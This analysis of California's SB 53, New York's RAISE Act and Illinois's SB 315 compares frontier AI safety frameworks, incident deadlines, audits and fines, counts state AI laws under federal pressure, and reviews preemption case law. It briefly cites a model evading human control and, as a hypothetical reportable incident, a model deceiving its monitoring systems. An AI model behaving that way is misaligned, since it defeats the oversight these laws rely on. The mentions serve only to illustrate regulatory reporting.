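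California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering ten topics. The framework must explain, for instance, how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 sets no standard for a good framework, but the attorney general can seek a fine from a developer that violates its own framework.

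The law covers only "catastrophic risks", meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evading human control.

### New York's two RAISE Acts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of SB 53. The text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) banned developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

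Legislators had already dropped two duties by then. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill they introduced in March would have made developers hire outside auditors and would have protected employees who report dangers or wrongdoing. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit duty as passed by New York and then lost in months of negotiation. But the text that passed in June had no audit duty, so Governor Kathy Hochul can't have removed it.

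eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul did want other changes, and first proposed cutting the maximum fine to $1 million and extending the deadline for reporting accidents from 72 hours to the 15 days California allows. Industry groups that had held fundraisers for her were lobbying hard at the time. She signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amend it, and complained in a memo that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

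On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment to New York's RAISE Act that replaced the text passed in June 2025 with one based on California's SB 53. The amendment removed the ban on risky releases, cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, and moved the start date to January 1, 2027. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Unlike California, New York also created an office, within its Department of Financial Services, that can write rules under the act and charge large developers for its running costs.

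The lobbying and the governor's own preference for California's terms are enough to explain the rewrite, and federal pressure probably wasn't the cause. Trump signed his order only days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but copying SB 53 gave New York no protection from it, because a leaked draft had criticised SB 53 directly. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought both states' laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

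### Illinois's stricter version

Illinois legislators took most of their text from the California and New York laws and generally chose the stricter version where the two differed, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). They also added a yearly outside audit. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, had earlier introduced a broader bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which covered chatbots as well as frontier models. The bill that passed, SB 315, kept an audit requirement but did not cover chatbots.

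The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. In California, the final Senate vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

There are reasons to discount the near-unanimous vote as evidence that frontier laws can win over both parties. Democrats control Illinois and did not need Republican votes, so Republicans gave up little by supporting the bill. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The vote also came weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, whose hacking abilities Didech mentioned at the signing.

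| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers, ten topics | Same ten topics | Same ten topics |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
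| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces | Attorney general; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; incident reports go to the new financial services office | Attorney general; incident reports go to the attorney general and the emergency management agency |
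| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

CSIS lists a 15-day deadline for Illinois, but the enacted text sets 72 hours.

Companies can mostly handle the differences between the laws by meeting the strictest rule. Suppose a developer finds at noon on June 1, 2027 that one of its models has been deceiving its monitoring systems in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. It must tell New York and Illinois by noon on June 4 and California by June 16. It will probably send one report to all three states by June 4.

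### Which words the states copied

SB 53 opens with a list of ways AI could benefit Californians, including "wildfire forecasting and prevention". The same phrase appears in New York's amendment (New York State Senate, 2026), although wildfires are a much smaller problem there. All three laws list the ten framework topics in the same order. Their definitions of catastrophic risk are worded almost identically, and all include an exception for lawful activity of the federal government.

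The few differences between the laws are small but sometimes matter. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A developer whose framework has little detail might satisfy California's law but not New York's.

The text seems to have spread partly through advocates. The California Legislature (2025) lists the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, among the three sponsors of SB 53, and Dougherty names its policy director, Scott Wisor, among the advocates who helped shape Illinois's bill. Newsom had also presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

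New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53 before anyone knew whether it worked. The law had been in force for less than three months when Hochul signed her amendment, and less than five when the Illinois legislature finished work on its bill. California's first summary of reported incidents is not due until 2027. The law therefore cannot have spread mainly because other states learned from its results. The remaining explanations are that they imitated a large state and that advocates carried the text from one legislature to the next.

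Lawyers disagree about how much the laws have converged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as an addition to an emerging patchwork. Part of the second paper's evidence is out of date, because it compares Illinois with casualty and cost thresholds that New York had repealed in March. The current laws are much more alike than that comparison suggests, and the audit is the only large difference in what they require of developers.

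### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared state bills (SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts) with the European Union's code of practice for AI models, the safety commitments that companies signed at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic.

CSIS found that the nine frameworks all rely on published safety frameworks backed by risk assessments, but differ in which models and risks they cover. The European rules set the threshold for their heaviest duties at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and let officials add smaller models. They also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, which no American state bill in the comparison does.

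CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that put three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the European rules would cover about six times as many models as the state laws. The estimates may understate the state laws' reach, because the state definitions also count the computation a developer uses to train a model further.

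CSIS attributes the agreement on method mostly to overlap among the people and companies involved, rather than to European influence. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and later chaired a working group on the European code. Largely the same few developers commented on each draft.

CSIS also concludes that the bills that became law were those closest to what companies already did, and the record mostly supports this. None of the later bills included SB 1047's shutdown requirement. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. According to CSIS, SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", because other states quickly moved towards it.

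But this is a small sample of six bills, of which three passed, one was vetoed, and two were still pending. Illinois also fits the pattern poorly, because its audit goes beyond what developers had been doing, and trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The two developers best known for frontier models still supported the bill, so Illinois shows that a state can add to the shared text when the main companies accept the addition. No state has yet done so when all of them were opposed.

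### Agreement on weak terms

The states have agreed on very little. CSIS describes the shared measures as "the minimum common denominator" that the parties would accept. The company practices the states copied into law were also weak. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34%.

The fines are small too. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Because the attorney general can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer has reason to keep the framework vague. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare, general description of its practices.

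The most serious loss is the power to stop a dangerous release, which none of the three laws now gives a state. New York's June 2025 text would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled Anthropic to keep Mythos from general release, as it did in April 2026.

I think the objection is right about how the laws compare with SB 1047, but it misses the direction of change since SB 53.

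New York's law has a shorter deadline and higher fines for repeat violations than California's, and it adds an office that can write rules. Illinois adopted New York's deadline and fines and added audits. The states have not raced to the bottom, since even after New York weakened its first version, its law was still stricter than California's on most points, with whistleblower protection the main exception.

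These laws turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, so a developer can no longer abandon its framework without publishing the change and its reasons. It can be fined for misleading the public about its risks, and in California and Illinois it cannot legally punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

The laws' weak terms may help them last. Large developers already published frameworks, so repeal would save them little, and they have less reason to fight these laws than businesses had to fight Colorado's. New York and Illinois also make large developers pay for administering the laws. That should protect enforcement better than Colorado's budget for 0.4 of a staff position, though developers could lobby to cut the fees.

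### Illinois's audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as SB 315, sets out how the audit works from January 1, 2028.

1. Each year a large developer chooses and pays an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and takes no notes away.
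3. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework section, describes any important departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The audit mainly covers whether a developer does what it promised. Wisor, who helped shape the bill, gave the example of a company that takes all four steps it promised but whose model is still risky to release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights adds that an auditor can't check a promise such as "we may also solicit external expert input". The developer also decides what to redact, and DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report.

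Bullock objects that AI developers pay their own auditors. Auditors will compete for the business of a handful of AI companies, and he expects a race to the bottom in which they try to cause their customers the least trouble. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result only partly solves this, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the next year. Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their own auditors, but a federal board inspects those auditors. Illinois has no such body, and Bullock points out that the act gives the state no explicit power to write rules for audits. He blames the state's limited capacity rather than the act's drafting, and would prefer federal licensing.

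TechNet, an industry group, objected from the other side that auditors would make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certification. Supporters answer that almost 18 months between signature and the first audits is enough time to develop both. Agreed standards would help answer both criticisms by making it harder for auditors to be arbitrary or lenient.

The audits will probably catch obvious failures, such as a test the developer promised and never ran. They are much less likely to show whether a model is safe. Illinois legislators have all of 2027 to delay or remove the audit requirement before it starts, as Colorado legislators did with theirs.

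### What happens when federal rules change

All three states allowed for a future federal rule on incident reporting. Suppose a federal agency issues guidance in 2027 that calls for reports within 72 hours. California's Office of Emergency Services could designate it as equivalent, and a developer could then meet its state reporting duty by following the federal guidance. If a new president withdrew the guidance in 2029, the office would have to revoke the designation, and the state's 15-day deadline would apply to that developer again.

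This makes the state law a fallback that doesn't need a new vote each time federal policy changes. The office may designate only federal rules that are substantially equivalent or stricter, so a weaker one can't replace the state's. Illinois lets a federal rule substitute for its whole act only if the rule also requires outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These clauses matter only if Congress leaves state law alone. If it set a ceiling on state rules, the wording of the federal law would determine which state requirements remained.

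Another, less obvious weakness of California's SB 53 is that it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. An administration that disliked the law could try to exempt a company from part of it by writing such a conflict into a contract, without going to Congress or to court.

### Beyond the three states

As of June 2026, frontier bills in Massachusetts and Michigan had not passed. The Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, closely follows SB 53. Michigan's H.B. 4668 shares less of the common text. It would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on its models over a year. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents. CSIS expects the Michigan bill to become more like SB 53 if it advances.

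States may adopt audit requirements separately from the rest of these laws. A 2026 New York bill, posted by Smith Moses, would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check that they follow their frameworks. If passed, it would restore a version of the duty that the state's legislators dropped in 2025. Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check developers' safety work. CSIS reports that Connecticut has also enacted a version of the idea.

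California, New York and Illinois are all large states that Democrats control, which is the pattern DellaVigna and Kim's estimates predict for a policy that starts in California. The 110 to 0 vote in Illinois therefore doesn't show whether such a law would win similar support where Republicans write the bills. The three states are still large enough to matter, with about 40% of the American AI market and only about 20% of the population, according to Illinois lawmakers' estimates.

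## What states enacted before and after the December 2025 executive order

Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of broadband money over their AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026), from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, counted 109 AI laws in 29 states by July 1, 2026, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025.

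The number of laws fell by a tenth and the number of states passing them fell by a quarter. Most of that decline was unrelated to the order.

### The four legislatures that did not meet

Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*). *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2026), which uses data from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), lists 11 AI laws passed in 2025 in Texas, six in Montana and five each in Nevada and North Dakota. Those legislatures had finished by early June 2025, so their laws fall before the July 1 cut-off. A fair comparison therefore covers only the 46 states whose legislatures met in both years.

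| | By July 1, 2025 | By July 1, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States with a new AI law, out of 50 | 39 | 29 |
| States with a new AI law, out of the 46 that met in both years | 35 | 29 |
| New AI laws, all states | 121 | 109 |
| New AI laws, the 46 states | About 94 | 109 |

The gap shrinks from ten states to six. If each state decided independently, the difference between two ordinary years would have a standard deviation of about four states, so a drop of six could easily be chance.

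The number of laws probably didn't fall in the 46 states. The estimate of 94 is rough because it subtracts the Florida tally's 27 laws from NYU's total of 121, and the two counts use different definitions of an AI law. But NYU's two totals differ by only 12, so the number in the 46 states fell only if Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota accounted for fewer than 12 of the 121 laws. That would be less than half their number in the Florida tally.

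Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1. Open sessions don't explain the mid-year gap, because states were also in session on that date in 2025, when seven more passed their first AI law of the year between July and December. But they do limit how large the final gap can be. Of the other 11 states, four had legislatures that never met and seven had finished their sessions without an AI law, though some of the seven may have had bills awaiting a governor's decision. By comparison, only four states went without a new AI law in all of 2025.

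Before the order, Brennen and colleagues predicted that shorter even-year sessions and the midterm campaign might also slow legislatures down in 2026. New Mexico is an extreme case. Its even-year sessions last at most 30 days and cover little beyond the budget unless the governor adds a subject, according to Niparko (2026), in *AI Regulation in 2026*.

### Counts for the whole year

Niparko, citing the NCSL, reports 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026 as of late November. The number enacted is higher than any published total for 2025, but those totals vary so much that the comparison is weak evidence of an increase. NYU counted 159 laws in 46 states, the tracking firm MultiState counted 144 in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the Consumer Federation of America counted 219. Mid-year counts differ even more, depending on the definition of an AI law. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues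 (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, found only 22 enacted by June 27, 2025, when NYU's count was close to 121.

Counts from two different years are comparable only if the same people made both in the same way. NYU's mid-year figures are comparable in this sense, and its full-year count for 2026 is due in December.

Even a perfect count would not establish the order's effect, because nobody knows how many laws states would have passed without it. The order applied to all fifty states on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. MultiState counted 99 laws in 2024 and 144 in 2025, an increase of 45%. If that growth would otherwise have continued, a rise from about 94 to 109 is a slowdown.

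States also faced a federal threat to their AI laws in 2025, so NYU's comparison lacks a baseline year free of federal pressure. Republicans in Congress spent that spring trying to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate struck it on July 1, the day NYU's comparison ends. Brennen and colleagues think the push for a moratorium "kick-started" several efforts in Democratic states, including New York's RAISE Act.

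### Which states passed fewer laws

By July 1, 2026, 61% of states with a Republican trifecta had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those with a Democratic one. At first, this seems to fit the idea that the order worked through party loyalty, in which case Republican states should have held back most.

Fourteen of the 23 Republican trifectas (61%) and 11 of the 16 Democratic ones (69%) had passed an AI law. But three of the Republican trifectas, Texas, Montana and North Dakota, held no session. Without them the Republican figure is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and the difference between the parties disappears. States with divided government lagged, and only four of the ten that met had passed an AI law. Divided states find most laws harder to pass, whether or not the federal government threatens them.

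Republican states also kept pace before the order. The Consumer Federation of America found that 62% of the AI laws signed in 2025 came from states Trump won in 2024, and he won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%.

Broadband money is a more direct test, because a state with more BEAD money to lose should be more cautious. Brennen found that the average BEAD allocation was $742 million for states with a new AI law and $921 million for states without one. Part of the difference comes from California, which had $1.86 billion at stake and had not yet passed its AI laws for the year. Counting California among the states with laws changes the averages to about $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen's article reverses these two figures, but his first pair of averages rules that out.) Texas, whose legislature didn't meet, also raises the average for states without laws because it has the largest allocation,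 about $3.3 billion. Excluding all four states with no session lowers that average to roughly $810 million, leaving little difference.

Total dollars are a poor measure of how much a state depends on its grant. New Mexico's $675 million is more than $300 per resident, while California's much larger grant is less than $50 per resident. It would be better to rank states by grant money per person or by the share of homes still without broadband, but nobody seems to have published such a ranking.

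### What the laws required

Most state AI laws were never likely to attract a federal lawsuit. MultiState sorted its 144 laws from 2025 by what they do. Sixty-seven dealt with deepfakes, 27 imposed no duty on anyone, and 22 applied only to government. Only 28, about a fifth, put specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Some laws even protect the use of AI. Montana's 2025 "right to compute" law, summarised in Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026), restricts what government may do to limit it.

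A count of all AI laws can't rule out a large effect on the small group of laws the order targeted. If federal pressure had halved the laws that put duties on companies, from 28 to 14, the total would have fallen by only about 10%, from 144 to 130, and a few more deepfake laws that year would have hidden the drop.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, complained that fifty states were "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. Using an earlier version of MultiState's count, the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, replied that only 26 of the laws enacted in 2025 directly regulated AI companies.

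### Chatbots and the subjects that grew

The laws of 2026 cover different subjects from those of 2025. The largest change was in companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Brennen counted more than 100 bills and 14 laws on them in 2026, with the laws coming from eight states with Republican trifectas and six with Democratic ones. In 2025 there were two laws, from California and New York. Most of the new laws build on those two, requiring a warning that the chatbot isn't human and steps to deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors. Republican bills were more likely to demand age checks and parental oversight. Oregon's law lets individuals sue, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by Engine, a group that represents startups.

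States also added consumer protections. At least six new laws, including ones in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, limit how health insurers may use AI. Connecticut and Nebraska regulated prices set by algorithm. States also passed 28 data centre laws by July 1, one more than a year earlier. For the first time, many of these put new controls on data centres instead of offering them tax breaks, including laws in Republican Alabama, Idaho and Oklahoma.

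The White House had signalled that it would leave much of this alone. Trump's order exempted child safety and data centres from the federal law his advisers were to propose. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), the White House also said it would not target laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children. Pluribus News' *States keep passing AI laws despite Trump’s push to stop patchwork* (2026) concludes that Trump's efforts probably changed the types of bills legislators passed but did little to limit their number.

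The second half of that conclusion is well supported. The first is harder to accept, because the change was under way before the order existed. When Brennen and colleagues wrote their 2025 report, Trump had considered such an order but not issued it, and they had already seen states move away from rules on algorithmic discrimination and towards transparency, consumer protection and chatbots. All of the dozens of broad algorithmic discrimination bills introduced in 2025 had failed. They also correctly predicted that states would concentrate in 2026 on the overlap between AI and child safety.

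Republican interest in chatbots wasn't new either. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five chatbot laws in 2025, while NYU counts two. Republicans sponsored two of the three laws missing from NYU's count, in New Hampshire and Utah. New Hampshire's law lets families sue and can make a chatbot's provider liable for endangering a child.

Federal policy may still have influenced the earlier shift. Brennen and colleagues attribute part of the retreat from discrimination rules to the administration's opposition to diversity programmes, which dates from January 2025. The order may also have encouraged some Republican legislators to choose a subject that would not bring pressure from the White House. But a story about a teenager harmed by a chatbot is persuasive in any state legislature, and the order can at most have strengthened a trend that already had many causes.

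The share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties barely changed, from 32% in 2025 to 31% in 2026. Republican and Democratic legislatures took up the same subjects separately. New York is still considering a broad AI law. In June, its Senate passed a bill similar to Colorado's original AI act and sent it to the Assembly. The bill would require independent audits of high-risk systems.

### Bills that federal pressure stopped

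The clearest evidence that the order had an effect comes from legislators who gave it as their reason for dropping a bill.

Two Louisiana legislators withdrew their AI bills after hearing that the state could lose BEAD broadband money. Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, had a bill on how insurers could use AI. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, had one bill to restrict commercial use of AI copies of a musician's voice or likeness and another to make employers disclose when they automate work with AI. Governor Jeff Landry also told Cox that the administration opposed his bills. "As much as I like my bills, our rural parishes need broadband," Cox said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

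The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state laws at that point, or the guidance that would define one. As of mid-June the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money from any state. So the threat stopped three bills without the administration carrying it out or even stating its terms. The vagueness probably helped, because legislators who can't tell whether a modest disclosure rule counts as onerous have reason to assume it does.

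The three bills also show that the order's exemptions did little to reassure legislators. Other states passed rules on AI in insurance the same year, and a law protecting musicians from imitation has little in common with the measures Trump complained about. Yet a Republican governor relayed the objection and a Republican legislator gave way.

Virginia is a more ambiguous case. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), a MultiState newsletter, reports that the BEAD threat influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills. A Republican governor had vetoed the Democrats' bill on high-risk AI a year earlier. Democrats had just gained a trifecta and could have passed it again, but the state instead enacted a study of independent bodies that would check AI systems. However, legislators across the country were abandoning high-risk AI bills for other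 reasons, and Colorado was about to replace the law that had inspired them.

The administration put direct political pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah. Utah's H.B. 286 was one of several frontier bills introduced in Republican-run states within weeks of the order. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists others in Nebraska and Tennessee, and all three bills would also have required developers to publish a plan for protecting children. None had become law by July, when Illinois was the only state about to enact a frontier law. The three failures fit a pattern in which Republican legislators are free to regulate chatbots but not the companies that build the most capable models. They are weak evidence for it, though, because most bills fail, and bills in Democratic Massachusetts and divided Michigan hadn't passed either.

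*Regulating AI could threaten federal broadband funding* (Davis, 2026) reports that New Mexico's broadband director, Jeff Lopez, told legislators in June that AI rules could put federal money at risk. The federal government had not yet released $293 million of the state's grant. Lopez's office had searched existing state law for conflicts with the order and found none. It had also advised legislators on AI bills during the 2026 session and offered to do so again. A Democratic state now has an official who routinely reviews AI bills for the risk to its federal funding, and some bills will presumably change before anyone introduces them.

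This tactic was in use before the order. In June 2025, California assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required internet providers to offer a $15 plan, because she feared the state would lose $1.86 billion in federal broadband funding.

### Legislators who went ahead

Legislators from both parties criticised Trump's order, and legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press. Illinois went furthest, passing its frontier AI law with only five votes against across both chambers. The law's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, described the state as "pretty independent".

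That vote was easier for Illinois Republicans, who were in the minority, than it would have been for Republicans in Louisiana. Illinois had a Democratic governor with no reason to pass on the White House's objections. In Louisiana, a single call to a friendly governor was enough. This suggests that federal pressure depends less on how much money a state stands to lose than on whether its leaders want to be on good terms with the president. If so, the pressure on Republican states could ease quickly under a Democratic president, and the same method could be used on Democratic governors to get the AI rules the new president wants.

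The documented withdrawals are three bills in one state, few compared with a hundred or more new laws. The true number must be higher, since most legislators who drop a bill never explain why. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which don't hold regular sessions in even years, return to session in early 2027, while Trump is still president. If states with Republican trifectas pass many chatbot laws that year but few that put duties on AI developers, as in 2026, the legislative calendar will no longer explain the pattern.

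## What courts allow the federal government to override

The Louisiana legislators who dropped their AI bills in 2026 were yielding to a threat that no court had tested. Judges have ruled on very few state AI laws, and most of those rulings are preliminary. The best evidence on whether the tools in Order 14365 would work comes from older cases about drugs, pork, sports betting and highway funding.

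### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption is when Congress writes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating something. No federal statute does this for AI laws in general. The closest is Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post and expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. In August 2025, a federal judge in Sacramento relied on it to strike down a California law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election deepfakes.

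In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. The Supreme Court found field preemption in *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988), where a Michigan law on gas companies' securities intruded on a comprehensive federal scheme. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority Is Limited* gives nuclear safety as another example. Federal AI law has no comparable scheme and consists mainly of a criminal statute on intimate images and a voluntary testing program.

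Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law when a company can't obey both. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), generic drug makers had to copy the brand-name label under federal rules, so they could not add the warning that state law required. Federal law also overrides a state law when a company could obey both but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress intended. The Supreme Court blocked a suit against Honda on this ground in 2000. The plaintiff argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag, but the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers phase in a mix of safety devices.

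Obstacle preemption is the most tempting kind for an administration without a statute, because almost any state law gets in the way of some federal goal. But the Court has become stricter about whose goals count. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), a company argued that Virginia's ban on uranium mining undermined federal support for nuclear power. The Court rejected the claim, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that judges must find a purpose to preempt in the statute's text and structure. A year later, in *Kansas v. Garcia*, the Court added that federal officers' enforcement priorities and preferences are not law and cannot displace state law.

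### Agency opinions, inaction and presidential policy

*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is the closest precedent for an agency that simply announces preemption. Diana Levine, of Vermont, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. A jury found the label's warning inadequate. Wyeth argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the label, and that the FDA had declared in 2006 that suits like hers interfered with its work.

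The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Levine. Federal rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning on its own, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law. The Court gave the FDA's declaration no weight because the agency had issued it without public comment and had reversed its long-standing view without a reasonable explanation.

Federal inaction is usually even less likely to override state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat propeller, although the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards. As in the net neutrality rulings, an agency's decision not to regulate can block state rules only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. The agency must also have intended to block them.

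The one real exception is in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The law interfered with the president's agreements with Germany and other countries, even though the Senate had never ratified them as treaties. If a president made an agreement with China on AI testing, a company might use this precedent against a conflicting state disclosure law. Order 14365 is a weaker basis because it rests on no such agreement. Its general goal of American AI dominance is much closer to the preferences that the Court dismissed in *Kansas v. Garcia*.

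Bullock expects the Justice Department to find few state AI laws that existing federal regulations preempt, because companies could already have sued on their own to block any costly law that was preempted. He also doubts that the FCC can preempt state AI laws, because its statute covers telecommunications services and AI is not one. He quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called the attempt to extend that statute to AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

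### Interstate commerce after the pork case

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts read that power as limiting state laws even when Congress has not acted. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly bars state laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts can also strike down a neutral law whose burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Arizona lost that case because it required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, mainly to improve the reputation of Arizona fruit.

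The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz revived the burden argument against state AI laws in September 2025, and the December order adopted the commerce theory. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows. California imports almost all its pork, so the cost fell mostly on farmers elsewhere. The producers admitted that the ban did not favour Californian farms but argued that it effectively regulated farming in other states. All nine justices refused to treat such effects as nearly automatic grounds for striking down a law.

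The same answer should apply to a frontier developer that follows California's safety rules nationwide because running two versions would cost more. Bullock thinks the main state AI laws would survive because they treat developers alike wherever they are based, and because it is up to New York's legislators to weigh the value of New York's safety rules.

He is probably right about the result, but *Ross* left more room for a challenge than Gorsuch's opinion suggests on its own. Six justices kept some form of the *Pike* test, and four would have let the pork producers try to prove their burden. A company with good evidence of heavy costs and little public benefit could still get a hearing. Frontier laws are poor targets because developers already did most of what the laws require. A law requiring an expensive audit for every customer would be a better target.

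### Why Washington can't simply order states to stop

In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorising sports betting, without making betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey tried to legalise it anyway. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban under the rule against commandeering the states, which bars Congress from telling a state legislature which laws to pass or keep.

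Under *Murphy*, Congress can override state law only if the federal law regulates private people or companies, or gives them rights. The Court's example was the Airline Deregulation Act, which in effect gives airlines a right to set their own fares. Courts could probably uphold a moratorium on state AI laws by the same reasoning if Congress worded it as a right of AI developers. A moratorium that only forbade state legislatures to act would be much more vulnerable.

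The rule limits the president at least as much. No federal official can order Governor JB Pritzker to stop enforcing Illinois's law. Order 14365 avoids the problem by relying on lawsuits against states and offers of money instead of orders. If a state signs an agreement not to enforce its AI law in return for a grant, the law treats that as the state's choice.

### Conditions on money Congress has already granted

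Congress can attach conditions to federal money. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The condition must serve the general welfare, relate to the programme's purpose, be clear to the states in advance, and not require anything unconstitutional. The threatened loss of money also must not be so large that states have no real choice. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress had left states without a real choice by threatening their existing Medicaid funding, which made up more than 10% of an average state's budget.

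The BEAD threat is far below that level. McGrail (2026), in *The AI Preemption Executive Order's BEAD Strategy Faces Steep Legal Hurdles*, estimates that even the most exposed states would lose only 2 to 3% of a year's spending. West Virginia would lose roughly $570 million, about 2.8% of its $20.4 billion budget. Bullock's view that the threat is arguably coercive looks weak on these numbers.

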